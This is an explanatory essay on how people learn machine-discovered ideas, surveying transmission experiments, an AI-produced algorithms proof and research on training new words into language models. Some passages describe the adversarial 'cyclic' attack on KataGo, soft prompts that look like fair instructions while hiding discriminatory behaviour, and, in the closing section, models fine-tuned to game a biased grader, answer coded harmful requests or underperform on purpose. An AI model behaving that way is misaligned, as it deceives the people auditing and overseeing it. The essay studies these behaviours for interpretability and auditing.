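The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. All other players were people. From the second generation on, players saw the scores of five earlier players and chose one to learn from. They watched that player's moves, repeated them, and then tried the same network alone. They knew that some earlier players might be machines, but not which ones. Each network was new to the player, so copying a particular route did not help in the final test.

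The strategy survived to the last generation in 9 of the 15 populations that had started with machines. In the other six, at least one person learned it from the machines but later generations lost it. Among the 600 people in the human-only populations, one person discovered it and four others learned it from that person.

Survival was a fairly easy test to pass because it depended only on a population's best players. People who learned directly from machines scored on average about 405 points more than people in the human-only populations. Three generations later, that advantage had shrunk to about 229 points, with a plausible range from 72 to 407. Brinkmann and colleagues also chose the game with care. In pilot experiments, people found the simpler strategies without help, and strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves were too hard to learn and pass on. The result therefore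 shows that people can preserve a machine's discovery after the machine is gone, but not how often real discoveries are hard enough to need a machine yet easy enough for people to learn and pass on.

After the lesson, players described their strategy in writing. In each generation of the machine-started populations, between about 30 and 50 percent of people mentioned accepting losses on purpose, compared with almost nobody in the human-only ones. These percentages include people who never learned the strategy, so the share among those who used it may well be higher. The written descriptions are the best evidence in any of these experiments that learners understood an idea they had seen only through examples. Still, many people either didn't learn the strategy or didn't put it into words.

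### Proofs that people rewrote

Mathematicians learn from machines differently, because a proof includes its reasons. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) disproved two assumptions about how long certain calculations must take. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The time that known methods needed grew with roughly the square of the list's length, and computer scientists had assumed that no method could lower that exponent of 2. The new method lowers it to 1.9992. For finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, the exponent falls from 3 to 2.9995.

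For a list of a million numbers, the smaller exponent alone would save only about 1 percent of the steps. The result matters because researchers had used the assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard too, including problems about fitting one polygon inside another.

Vassilevska Williams wrote in a note on the paper that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, and that the two of them had simplified and strengthened it. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed the same month.

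Simplifying a proof is a good test of understanding. A reader can check each line without seeing why the proof works, but someone who shortens it has to know which steps are unnecessary. Pelrine's wins over Leela Zero are similar evidence, since in both cases people used a machine's idea to do something the machine had not done with it. The evidence from mathematics is less clear, though, because AI systems can also simplify proofs, and it is hard to tell from a shorter proof how much of the shortening people did.

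### Who named the ideas

In several of these cases people coined names from ordinary words, but the learners rarely needed them. Wang and colleagues called their attack "cyclic" because the stones KataGo loses form a loop, and the name spread among researchers. KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training, which for a time almost stopped the original adversary, but the adversary regained many of its wins after more training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new versions of the attack still beat the retrained KataGo in more than half of games, and it also calls these attacks "cyclic". It names the individual adversaries too, including "big-adversary", which forms a larger ring than the original.

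"Cyclic" describes a shape that any Go player can see, so the attack is easy to refer to. The word doesn't explain how to carry out the attack, which Pelrine learned from game records.

The psychologists' labels worked in much the same way. Callaway and colleagues write of "backward planning" and Brinkmann and colleagues of the "loss strategy", but these terms were for other researchers and the people who coded the written answers. The tutor taught through corrections and penalties, and the network players learned by watching moves. In mathematics, the full title of Alman and Vassilevska Williams's paper refers to triangles in "sparse lopsided graphs", combining two standard terms from the study of networks with an everyday adjective. A title is only slight evidence about what a proof contains, but this one fits the pattern that people describe a machine's idea in existing words when those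 are adequate.

All of these ideas can be put into a sentence or two, unlike the vectors from AlphaZero, so they are weak evidence on whether harder concepts need names. A small change to the transmission experiment could test part of this. Brinkmann and colleagues collected the players' written strategies but did not pass them on. In the six populations that lost the strategy, a later player who had read "take the losses first" might have preserved it. Comparing players given that sentence, a coined word or only the moves would show how much a name adds.

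## Training a new word into a language model

Language models allow a more direct test of what a name can do than lessons for people have so far, because an engineer can add a word to a model's vocabulary, train it to mean something, and measure how the model responds when someone uses it. Hewitt and colleagues tried this method, neologism learning, on a small scale in their position paper. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) then tested it on more concepts.

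### Soft prompts and words for pictures

Neologism learning builds on earlier work that trained a model's input and left the model unchanged. In 2021, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant introduced prompt tuning, which puts a short sequence of extra embeddings, called a soft prompt, before every input and adjusts the embeddings until a frozen language model does well at a task. A soft prompt acts like an instruction, but people can't read it because its embeddings don't match any existing words.

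A year later, Gal and colleagues introduced textual inversion for programs that make pictures from written descriptions. They used a few photographs of one object, such as somebody's favourite mug, to train the embedding of a new word, without changing the program itself. Anyone could then use the word in a sentence, for instance to ask for a picture of that mug on a beach.

Neologism learning does something similar for text, but the new word stands for a kind of answer instead of an object. The arithmetic is the same as for a soft prompt. However, a soft prompt goes in front of every input, while Hewitt and colleagues intended people to type their new words when they want, alongside any other words.

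### Adding a row to the table

To create a word for short answers, written *~short* to keep it apart from the English word, an engineer adds a row to the model's embedding table and copies an existing word's numbers into it. In the ICLR paper, the word for short answers started as a copy of "accurate", which has little to do with length. Had it started as a copy of "brief", the model might have given short answers before any training.

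The engineer then needs training examples. Hewitt and colleagues took 700 questions from LIMA, a public collection of varied questions and instructions, and added "Give me a ~short answer" to each. A stronger model, told to be as concise as possible, wrote the preferred answers, but the training examples left out that instruction. The rejected answers were normal responses from the model being trained. Three samples for each question gave 2,100 training examples.

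For each example, the computer works out how a small change to each number in the new row would affect the model's probabilities for the two answers. It then changes the numbers slightly to favour the preferred answer. This is gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, except that every other number in the model stays fixed. In Mistral 7B, a model with about seven billion weights, the new row has 4,096 numbers.

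If a prompt doesn't contain the new word, the model processes it with the same embeddings and weights as before, because it looks up a row of the table only when that row's word appears in the text. The model also scores every item in its vocabulary as a possible next word, so the new word could take a little probability from the others. Hewitt and colleagues prevent this by setting the new word's score to minus infinity, which leaves the other probabilities unchanged. Two answers to the same prompt can still differ, as they could before, because the model usually picks its words at random according to their probabilities.

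### The two losses

A loss is a number that training tries to make smaller. The simplest one for this purpose is the likelihood loss:

−log p(c | x)

Here *x* is the request, *c* is the preferred answer, and p(c | x) is the probability that the model writes *c* in reply to *x*. A model writes one piece of text at a time, so p(c | x) is the product of the probabilities of the pieces. If an answer has three pieces with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the product is 0.0125 and the loss is 4.4. Raising the last probability to 0.4 lowers the loss to 3.0.

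The likelihood loss ignores the rejected answer, *r*. Hewitt and colleagues got better results with a preference loss called APO-up, which uses both answers and compares the model with its original version, p₀:

−log σ(β log [p(c | x) / p(r | x)] − β log [p₀(c | x) / p₀(r | x)]) − log σ(β log [p(c | x) / p₀(c | x)])

The function σ (sigma) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and 0 into 0.5. The constant β, which is 0.2 in the position paper, controls how soon further improvement stops lowering the loss much. Everything up to the second "log σ" is the loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for training models on pairs of answers. It gets smaller as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the original model. The rest gets smaller as the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was under the original model.

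The extra part of the loss penalizes training that makes the preferred answer less likely. Suppose the original model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected answer −40. Before training, each part of the loss is 0.69, so the total is 1.39. If training lowers these log-probabilities to −70 and −90, the DPO part drops almost to zero because the rejected answer's log-probability fell much further. But the extra part rises to 2.13 because the preferred answer is now less likely, so the total increases. If training instead raises the preferred answer to −45 and lowers the rejected one to −50, the total falls to 0.06. In early experiments with DPO alone, both answers became less likely and the model's text turned incoherent.

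Both papers by Hewitt and colleagues print a plus sign where the formula above has a minus before the original model's ratio. This is probably a misprint. The position paper explains that the loss measures improvement relative to the original ratio, which requires a minus, as does standard DPO. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method with a minus. Even if the original experiments used a plus, the DPO part would still push the new embedding in the same direction for each example, though with a different strength, because the original model's ratio never changes.

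### Length, variety and quality

The position paper's three experiments used Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. In the first, the new word replaced "Ensure" in requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words", and its embedding began as a copy of the one for "Ensure". To make the preferred answers, Hewitt and colleagues had a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, write a response, then kept telling it how many words to add or cut until the length was right. The rejected answer was Gemini's first attempt.

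Gemma never met the length limits on the test questions when the request used the ordinary word. With the new word, it met them much more often, and it adjusted the length of its answers when the request named a different range. So the new word could be combined with ordinary numbers, much as a verb can. The new word helped less with content. One tiramisu recipe reached the required length with sections on troubleshooting and variations, but its steps never used the ladyfingers it listed as an ingredient.

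Another word stood for variety. Gemini wrote several answers to the same question, seeing its earlier ones each time and trying to differ from them. The preferred answer was the latest, and the rejected one was the answer just before it. Hewitt and colleagues then tested the word on guessing a number from 1 to 9, a task unlike its training.

Random guessing finds a given number within ten tries 69 percent of the time, since 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 0.69. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 tries it had only about a 20 percent chance of success. The new word made its guesses much more varied. This shows that the word's effect carried over from written answers to a different kind of task, although a random number generator would guess better.

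The experiment on quality is the only one of the three meant to convey a concept from the machine to people. Gemma answered each question seven times and rated its own answers from 1 to 5. The training used the highest-rated answer as the preferred example and the lowest-rated as the rejected one, so that the new word, written *~good*, would stand for whatever Gemma rates highly. When Hewitt and colleagues asked for "extremely ~good" answers, Gemma rated them 3.8 on average. It rated "extremely not ~good" answers 3.2 on average, although the training had never included "not".

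Gemma gives most answers a 4, so a gap of 0.6 is fairly large. But the experiment doesn't compare *~good* with the plain English word "good", which might have produced a similar gap. People learned from reading the answers. A request for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not ~good" produced a refusal, and Gemma tended to give low marks to answers that refused or disputed the question, even when they were right to do so. That is useful to know, but someone could have found it by sorting the rated answers, without training a new word.

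### Seven concepts and five themes

The ICLR paper used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a newer and somewhat larger model, and trained one word for each of seven concepts. Hewitt and colleagues tested the words on 100 new questions and measured how much of the gap each one closed:

(score with the new word − original score) / (score of the training answers − original score)

A result of 0 percent means the word had no effect, and 100 percent means the answers showed the concept as strongly as the training answers did.

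| Concept | Measure | Original answers | Training answers | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | words | 778 | 1,512 | 36% |
| Short text | words | 787 | 90 | 105% |
| Single sentence | sentences | 42.9 | 1.2 | 98% |
| Using "like" | share of all words | 0.3% | 9.0% | 103% |
| Flattery | 1–10 rating by Gemini | 1.6 | 8.5 | 103% |
| Refusal | 1–10 rating by Gemini | 1.3 | 9.1 | 95% |
| Wrong answers | 1–10 rating by Gemini | 1.3 | 7.6 | 103% |

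The average is 92 percent, or 101 percent excluding the word for long text. That word produced answers of about 1,040 words, compared with 1,512 in the training answers. A score above 100 percent isn't necessarily better. For example, the word for short text cut answers to around 55 words, while its training examples averaged 90.

The choice of loss mattered most for the harder concepts. With the likelihood loss, the average share of the gap closed fell to 70 percent. The word for long text closed only 4 percent of the gap, the word for "like" 30 percent and the word for flattery 65 percent. The two losses did about equally well on the words for short text and single sentences, and the likelihood loss did slightly better on the word for wrong answers.

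Hewitt and colleagues also trained words for five themes from AxBench, a benchmark for methods that steer language models. The themes included islands, payments and forms of the verb "write". In one training example for an islands word, the question was how to get promoted, and the preferred answer described feeling "surrounded by water with no way to get to the promotion mainland". A Gemini model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on its use of the theme, its fluency and how well it followed the request. The overall score combined the three and was zero if any of them was zero.

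The new words averaged 1.79 out of 2, compared with 1.82 for the training answers, which Gemma had written itself with a description of the theme in its prompt. The new words thus worked about as well as the descriptions, but they gave Gemma no new ability.

### Using new words together

A word is more useful when people can combine it with others. In the ICLR paper, words trained only on "Give me a ~short answer" and its equivalents were less effective in other sentences. Averaged over five of the concepts, they closed 101 percent of the gap when the request kept its original wording, 75 percent when it was rephrased and 52 percent when it used two new words at once. Training each word in 16 different sentences, some with "not", raised the last two figures to 96 and 76 percent, but usually took about ten times as many training steps.

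Hewitt and colleagues also trained three words together, for answers that were short, answers that contained more numbers, and answers to which a Gemini model assigned a higher probability than a reference answer. The first two goals conflict because a shorter answer has less room for numbers. People don't have a word for the last property and couldn't easily judge it by reading. Hewitt and colleagues compared the trained words with few-shot prompting, which put five training examples in the prompt.

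| Request | Five examples in the prompt | New words |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Numerical | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Probable | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Short and numerical | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Short and probable | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Numerical and probable | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| All three | 0.39 | 0.48 |

For requests with more than one goal, the score is the harmonic mean of the goals' success rates, which is low if any one rate is low. With all three goals (short, numerical and probable), the new words succeeded 39, 47 and 67 percent of the time, against 40, 87 and 24 percent for the examples. The ordinary averages are almost the same, at 51 and 50 percent, so the new words score higher because their success rates are more even across the goals.

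The examples worked as well as the new words, or better, when the request involved only short and numerical answers, which are easy to show. The new words worked better for probable answers, which are hard to recognize from five examples. But the word for probable answers had also picked up some of the meaning of "short". When the request was only for a probable answer, 63 percent of Gemma's answers were also short. Hewitt and colleagues think Gemma learned part of the word's meaning from short answers that were also probable. The word did not always have this effect, since only 4 percent of answers were short when the request was for numerical and probable answers.

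Words trained separately don't always combine well. Park and colleagues trained one word for answers under 50 words and another, *~kidmode*, for answers aimed at schoolchildren. Each worked by itself on Mistral 7B. When a request used both, answers were still fairly short, but *~kidmode* closed only 23 percent of its gap, compared with 69 percent when used alone.

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, dealt with this by training a new word for "and". They first trained words for requirements that a computer can check, such as answering in Spanish or in 10 to 50 words. Then they froze those words and trained the joining word on pairs of them. With the joining word, Qwen3-8B met both requirements 76.9 percent of the time on pairs that included a requirement left out of the joining word's training. It did so 66.4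 percent of the time with the ordinary English "and" between the two new words, and 62.1 percent with nothing between them.

This is some evidence against the hope that a new word will immediately fit into existing language. The ordinary "and" helped, but not as much as an "and" trained for the purpose. The order of the new words also mattered more than it would with normal words. With three requirements, changing which new word came first changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on average.

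Other results are more encouraging. *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) trained words for skills instead of styles. In one test, a small model learned operations on strings of digits, such as moving each digit one place to the right, so that 472 becomes 247. Each new word consisted of 20 trained embeddings instead of one. The words worked in combination with an operation that was absent from their training, and two words trained separately worked together in one request.

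How well the new words combined depended on their training examples. For an operation that replaces odd digits with 0 and even digits with 1, a word trained only in isolation combined correctly with an operation left out of training 36 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for a word trained on mixtures of up to three operations. Words with more than about 20 embeddings still worked in familiar combinations but did worse in new ones. Limiting what a word can hold may force it to keep only what applies widely, which fits the research on colour and kinship terms, where useful words leave out detail.

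Berthon and colleagues also found that ordinary words can trigger a skill in this way. They asked several open models to apply the logical operation XOR, which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. Adding the name "XOR" to a prompt with three examples improved accuracy more than adding a written definition. Neither the name nor a definition helped with the opposite operation, XNOR, whose name is about 15 times rarer in print. The models had probably seen "XOR" often enough to connect the name with the procedure, which is roughly the kind of connection neologism learning creates on purpose.

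### Whether a plain instruction would do

A new word is worth training only if it does something that existing words can't do as easily. Park and colleagues compared their words with the written instructions used to produce the training answers. The word for short answers did about as well as its instruction, closing 95.5 percent of the gap compared with 94.8 percent. *~kidmode* did worse than its instruction, closing 69 percent compared with 86 percent.

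Park and colleagues also compared the new words with LoRA, a common method that adjusts a model through a small set of added weights. The new words did better, and they required training only 4,096 numbers instead of about 3.4 million. But Park and colleagues did not tune LoRA's settings, and some of their LoRA answers repeated the same sentences until they hit the length limit. They work at Columbia University, as does Hewitt, so this may not be a fully independent replication.

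Radevski and colleagues tested their new words on unseen pairs of requirements. The words scored higher than written instructions on Qwen3-8B (76.9 versus 71.8 percent) but lower on Gemma3-4B (37.4 versus 39.9 percent). Using both together scored 76.3 percent on Qwen3-8B and 49.5 percent on Gemma3-4B, so the new words seem to improve results when added to instructions, even when they can't replace them.

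In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) trained a new word on definitions instead of examples. They took 20 paragraphs defining "hallucinations", the false but plausible statements that language models produce, and replaced that term with the new word throughout. They then adjusted the word's embedding so that the frozen model, Llama 3.1 8B, predicted the paragraphs as well as possible. Telling the model not to generate the new word cut false answers to 1,000 factual questions from 28.7 to 21.9 percent, but it also cut correct answers from 25.1 to 17.6 percent, because the model declined to answer more often. Telling it in plain English not to generate hallucinations cut false answers slightly further, to 19.1 percent, and correct answers to 15.5 percent.

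These comparisons don't show that new words generally work better than instructions. The new words helped most where the model followed instructions poorly, as Gemma 2B did with length, or where a good instruction was hard to write, as with answers that Gemini rates as probable. The second case is closer to the original purpose of naming machine concepts.

Adding a new word has a practical advantage over retraining the model. In Berthon and van der Schaar's *Reasoning with Neologisms*, ordinary fine-tuning made a model lose skills it had learned earlier, while new words could not affect those skills because the weights stayed the same. Fine-tuned skills combined better with other skills than those taught through new words, but the difference shrank in larger models.

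### What the method can't do yet

Training can make a new embedding's norm (its length as a vector) unusually large, and Hewitt and colleagues worried about how such an embedding would behave in general. They tried a penalty of 0.1 times the amount by which the norm exceeds 1. This improved results on most kinds of request, but two new words used together closed only 54 percent of the gap, down from 76 percent, and combining words is one of the main reasons to have them.

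A small norm also doesn't guarantee a simple meaning. Sastre and Rosá point out that researchers, including themselves, have trained a single embedding from which a frozen model can reproduce a long passage word for word. An embedding can therefore hold much more detail than people put into a word, and some of that detail may have little to do with the concept.

In Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, the model can read the new word but can't write it. They hope to teach models when to use such words. Park and colleagues let their model write the new words, and it sometimes produced made-up words such as "Poornessily" when they asked about *~kidmode*. They suspect that these were failed attempts to write *~kidmode*, which had never appeared in the answers the model was trained on.

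Training an embedding may not be necessary with a strong enough model. Hewitt and colleagues defined a made-up word in an ordinary prompt by giving ten questions, each with an accepted and a rejected answer. Across five concepts, Gemma-3-4B-IT closed 46 percent of the gap this way, compared with 101 percent for trained embeddings. The stronger Gemini-2.5-Flash closed 96 percent, and Gemini-2.5-Pro 86 percent. Learning from examples in a prompt is also closer to how people learn words, and it works on models whose embedding tables the public can't change. A trained embedding avoids repeating the examples, but that matters less if models need only a few.

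The most important limit is that nearly all of these words stand for concepts people could already name, such as brevity, flattery or islands. The exceptions are Gemma's concept of a good answer and Gemini's concept of a probable one, and even there researchers knew which score they were training the word to raise. In the position paper, Hewitt and colleagues suggest training a word on pairs of behaviours whose difference people don't yet understand. If this worked, the word would reliably change what a model did, but people would still have to find out what it meant.

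## Asking a model what its new word means

Training a new word produces a row of several thousand numbers, which people can't interpret. This hardly matters for a word like *~short*, because the researchers chose the concept in advance, but it would matter for a word trained on a difference that nobody can yet describe.

Hewitt and colleagues found that they could ask the model what a new word means, since the word can go anywhere an ordinary word can. They call the model's reply a self-verbalization. They were surprised that this worked, because the training examples contained only requests and answers, never a description of the word. The model also can't guess the meaning from the spelling, because names like *~wrong* are for people and the model receives only the embedding.

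### Synonyms and a questionnaire

The simplest approach is to ask the model for five synonyms. The prompt also includes the sentence from training, such as "Give me a ~wrong answer", so that the word appears in a familiar setting. Hewitt and colleagues write the start of the reply themselves, up to where the list begins, and let the model continue. This makes the model list synonyms without suggesting which ones to give.

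For *~wrong*, a new word trained on incorrect answers, Gemma-3-4B-IT listed "small", "tiny", "little", "mini" and "micro". It gave the same five words each time it was asked, and none of them has much to do with being wrong.

They also used a questionnaire of 12 questions: four requests, each in three versions. The requests were for synonyms, a description of the answers the word stands for, the tone Gemma would use, and an instruction that would produce the same behaviour. One version contained only the request, another added that the user wanted to understand Gemma's behaviour, and the third added that the user wanted to understand Gemma as a language model.

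Some of the model's replies about *~wrong* were nearly right. In one, it said that such answers show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". In another, it called them "a digital shrug, a refusal to engage fully with the question". Other replies were no help. In two, the model promised a friendly and helpful tone, and in one it proposed answering every question with a random word from a list that included "banana" and "bicycle".

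For comparison, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma nearly the same questions without the new word. They gave both sets of replies to a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which condensed them into one instruction. For *~wrong*, the instruction was to be either enthusiastic and slightly confused or "completely unhelpful and brief", and often to answer with a random word from a small list or a random string of characters, without complete sentences.

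### Plug-in evaluation

A model can give a fluent but false description of a new word, so Hewitt and colleagues test each description with plug-in evaluation. They replace the new word in the request with its description and measure whether the model behaves the same way. For example, "Give me a ~short answer" might become "Give me a precise answer". They score each description as they scored the new words, by the share of the gap it closes.

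| Concept | Long description | New word | Best synonym | Most common synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 127% | 103% | 24% | 13% |
| Short text | 110% | 105% | 58% | 36% |
| Flattery | 100% | 103% | 33% | 17% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Refusal | 76% | 95% | 44% | 23% |
| Long text | 39% | 36% | 24% | −1% |
| Using "like" | 32% | 103% | 5% | 2% |
| Average | 83% | 92% | 39% | 25% |

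On average, the long descriptions did nearly as well as the new words, but some did much worse. The description of the "like" word specified a "solitary, introspective, and slightly awkward tone" and mentioned "like" only as one of several fillers. "Like" made up 3.1 percent of Gemma's words with that description and 9.3 percent with the new word.

The description of *~wrong* scored higher than the word. The score rated how wrong the answers were, and a random string of characters is about as wrong as an answer can be. But if the goal is to match the new word, scoring too high is also an error. Across the seven concepts, the descriptions' scores differed from their words' scores by about 18 points on average, counting differences in both directions.

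Single synonyms did much worse. The best synonym's score also overstates how well someone would do by picking a synonym in advance, because the best one was chosen after seeing the scores.

But a synonym that scores low in plug-in evaluation can still be correct and useful to people. Gemma's synonyms for the word trained on long answers included "detailed", "lengthy" and "comprehensive", which most people would accept. Yet asking for a "detailed" answer shortened Gemma's answers slightly, from 778 words to 733. Gemma already writes at length, and even the trained word closed only about a third of the gap.

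### The word "lack"

The idea of testing descriptions this way came from an informal early experiment. Hewitt and colleagues had trained a word on single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms. Gemma's reply falsely described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and the synonyms it listed included "no", "absence", "void" and "lack".

The researchers had hoped for something like "short" or "concise", and at first they took "lack" for a failure, according to Hewitt's blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*. But when they asked Gemma to "give me a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes about 65 percent of the gap. Its tiramisu recipe was now mainly "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The post adds that asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce this terse tone.

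The word "lack" also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, where the median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that affects models as the neologism does, though the two seem unrelated to people.

The obvious question is whether any odd word in that position would have done the same. The paper has no test with randomly chosen words, but its appendix lists scores for all of Gemma's suggested synonyms, which serve as a partial control. These are the results for the single-sentence concept:

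| Request | Average number of sentences |
|---|---|
| No added request | 42.9 |
| "record" answer | 42.8 |
| "citation" answer | 37.1 |
| "verbatim" answer | 29.3 |
| "declaration" answer | 21.5 |
| "text" answer | 17.7 |
| "lack" answer | 15.8 |
| "assertion" answer | 13.1 |
| "statement" answer | 7.0 |

"Record" had no effect, so not every word works. But "text" shortened Gemma's answers almost as much as "lack" did. The word adds almost no meaning here, since all of Gemma's answers are text. The word-count results are similar. The average length fell from 787 words to 597 when Gemma was asked for an "accurate" answer, to 569 for a "corresponding" one and to 381 for an "identical" one. Gemma seems to write less in response to many requests of the form "Give me a ... answer", perhaps because they suggest that the user wants one brief reply.

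It is therefore fairer to compare "lack" with a typical word in the same position than with no request at all. The seven other words in the table average about 24 sentences, which makes the effect of "lack" much less striking. A test with a hundred random nouns and adjectives would be easy to run, and might shrink the effect further or restore it.

The word's effect on other models also needs careful interpretation. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so they may share quirks. Paper Notes, a website that summarises conference papers, reports that the ICLR version of the paper by Hewitt and colleagues adds OpenAI's GPT-5, whose answers fell from 29 sentences to 5.5. It also reports that GPT-5 sometimes mentioned "laconic", which means using few words. If GPT-5 read "lack" as a misspelling of "laconic", that would explain the shorter answers. An earlier version of the paper notes that "lack"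 and "laconic" share no word pieces in the model's vocabulary, but a model can connect two words that share none.

Nobody asked people how they would interpret the request, either. A person told to give "a lack answer" might well guess that something should be missing and leave most of the answer out. The claim that "lack" is a synonym only for machines is also a claim about people, but the evidence covers only machines.

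Some other examples are weaker. Hewitt and colleagues also count "unrivaled" as a machine-only synonym for flattery, but it is already a word of praise. It raised the flattery rating only from 1.6 to 3.3 out of 10, while the training answers scored 8.5.

### Causing the behaviour and giving the meaning

Plug-in evaluation shows that a description causes a behaviour. Hewitt and colleagues want to go further and conclude that the description tells people what the word means to the model. The questionnaire replies in the appendix give several reasons to hesitate before drawing that conclusion.

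Part of what Gemma reports may be left over from before training, because each new embedding starts as a copy of an existing word's. The "like" word started as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The word for short answers started as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. Asking for an accurate answer already makes Gemma briefer, so those synonyms could do fairly well in plug-in evaluation without reflecting anything the training had added.

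Researchers could check for this by training the same word from several starting points and trusting only the descriptions that recur. The follow-up by Park and colleagues on Mistral 7B is reassuring, because both of their words started as "general", yet the model gave "brief" and "succinct" as synonyms for *~short*, and "childlike" and "simple" for *~kidmode*. It also suggested "momentary" and "fleeting" for *~short*, which describe short times rather than short texts.

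Another problem is that the description may not come from the model's account of itself. When asked what flattering answers are like, Gemma wrongly called them "almost robotic" in one reply and a playful way of avoiding the question in two others. But when the questions were about tone, Gemma called the user "a brilliant and insightful person", because the new word in the prompt was having its usual effect. Gemini's summary correctly listed a warm compliment to the user first, and it scored 100 percent. Gemini could have worked that out from the flattery itself, without using Gemma's descriptions of it.

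Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with the "like" word. An easy test would be to show Gemini a dozen ordinary answers that Gemma wrote with the new word, without any questions about its meaning. If Gemini's description were just as good, asking Gemma would have added nothing. The description would still be useful, but it would be an outside observer's account of the word's effects.

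A description can also score highly when the behaviour it describes differs from the training answers, as happened with *~wrong*. Those answers came from a model told to be factually wrong, fatally flawed or otherwise incorrect, while Gemini's description calls for random words and broken sentences. Both kinds of answer earn high ratings for wrongness, but a person who read only the description would expect gibberish and might believe a confident false statement.

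A stricter version of the test could compare the answers themselves. For instance, researchers could take answers the model wrote with the new word and calculate the probability the model assigns to them when the description replaces the word. This would also help with concepts that nobody can name, because counting sentences or asking for a rating requires researchers to know what the concept is.

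### Soft prompts that resemble the wrong text

Researchers already had reason to be wary of reading meaning into trained embeddings. A common way to interpret a soft prompt was to replace each of its embeddings with the closest existing word and read the result. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can be very misleading.

They looked for soft prompts that performed a task well and, at the same time, matched a text of their own choosing. To find them, they kept GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, frozen and adjusted only the soft prompt, so as to make the following quantity as small as possible:

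task loss + γ · ‖p − e‖² / L

Here *p* is the soft prompt, *e* holds the embeddings of the chosen text, *L* is the number of word pieces in that text, and γ (gamma) is the weight given to closeness to the text. They set γ to 0.01.

The researchers tried 62 irrelevant texts on each of five tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic or judging whether a film review was positive. On average, accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.3 percent compared with soft prompts that didn't have to match any text. One prompt sorted news stories with 89.2 percent accuracy while matching, word for word, an instruction to combine "Fact 1 and Fact 2". Another judged film reviews while matching a line of computer code. Prompts that matched a correct description of the task did no better than those that matched irrelevant texts.

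This is possible because many different embeddings have the same closest word. Suppose a model has only two words, "yes" with the embedding (1, 0) and "no" with (0, 1), and the closest word is the one with the larger weighted sum. A trained embedding of (5, 4) scores 5 for "yes" and 4 for "no", so its closest word is "yes". An embedding of (1, −3) scores 1 and −3, so its closest word is also "yes". The two embeddings are very different inputs, and the model's many layers can turn that difference into different behaviour.

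Khashabi and colleagues warned that someone could exploit this. A company could sell a soft prompt for ranking job applications that reads as a fair instruction but discriminates against a minority group.

The result doesn't carry over directly to self-verbalization, because Hewitt and colleagues ask the model for a description and then test it, instead of looking up the closest word. The effect was also weaker for very short prompts, and a neologism is usually a single embedding. Prompts of four word pieces that had to stay accurate matched the chosen text less than 60 percent of the time. On the other hand, it was easier to make an accurate prompt match a chosen text in larger models, and GPT-2 was tiny by later standards.

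Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) later found a better way to read soft prompts. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, they had the model describe in words the activations that a soft prompt produces while the model is running. The descriptions were often accurate, and they became more faithful as the prompts got better at their tasks. A more elaborate version of the method also picked up biased features, which tended to appear when the model's predictions were biased. So the failure of the closest-word method doesn't mean that trained embeddings can't be described.

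### Training models to describe themselves

Research on fine-tuned models gives a better idea of how far to trust a model's account of what it has learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model so that each had one known habit, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of added weights, to make every copy describe its own habit when asked. They also attached the adapter to copies with habits that had not been used in its training.

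Without the adapter, models from the Qwen3 family described their habits correctly less than 10 percent of the time, whatever their size. With it, the smallest model succeeded 37.7 percent of the time, and a model with 14 billion weights succeeded 77.3 percent of the time. The comparison with neologisms isn't exact, because fine-tuning changes the whole model and the habits were often narrow or rare. Still, the results suggest that models rarely answer well when simply asked, and that training them to describe themselves helps a lot.

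The adapter's reports also tended to miss the underlying pattern. One model had learned 52 habits that earned high marks from an automated grader with known biases. The adapter brought out 16 of them, compared with 2 without it, but the model never said that it was trying to please the grader. Nine other models had learned to answer harmful requests written in code. For seven of them, at least one report revealed that the model would comply with harmful requests, but the reports never mentioned the code.

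There were false alarms too. With the adapter, two models that had learned to underperform on purpose reported this kind of behaviour in 33 percent of replies, while similar models that had not learned to do this reported it in 15.8 percent.

People would want a new word for a machine concept to capture the pattern underlying the sixteen tricks. A list of the tricks is useful to a safety auditor, but it doesn't identify the concept that explains them. The method also depends on habits that people could already describe, because the researchers needed correct descriptions to train the adapter.

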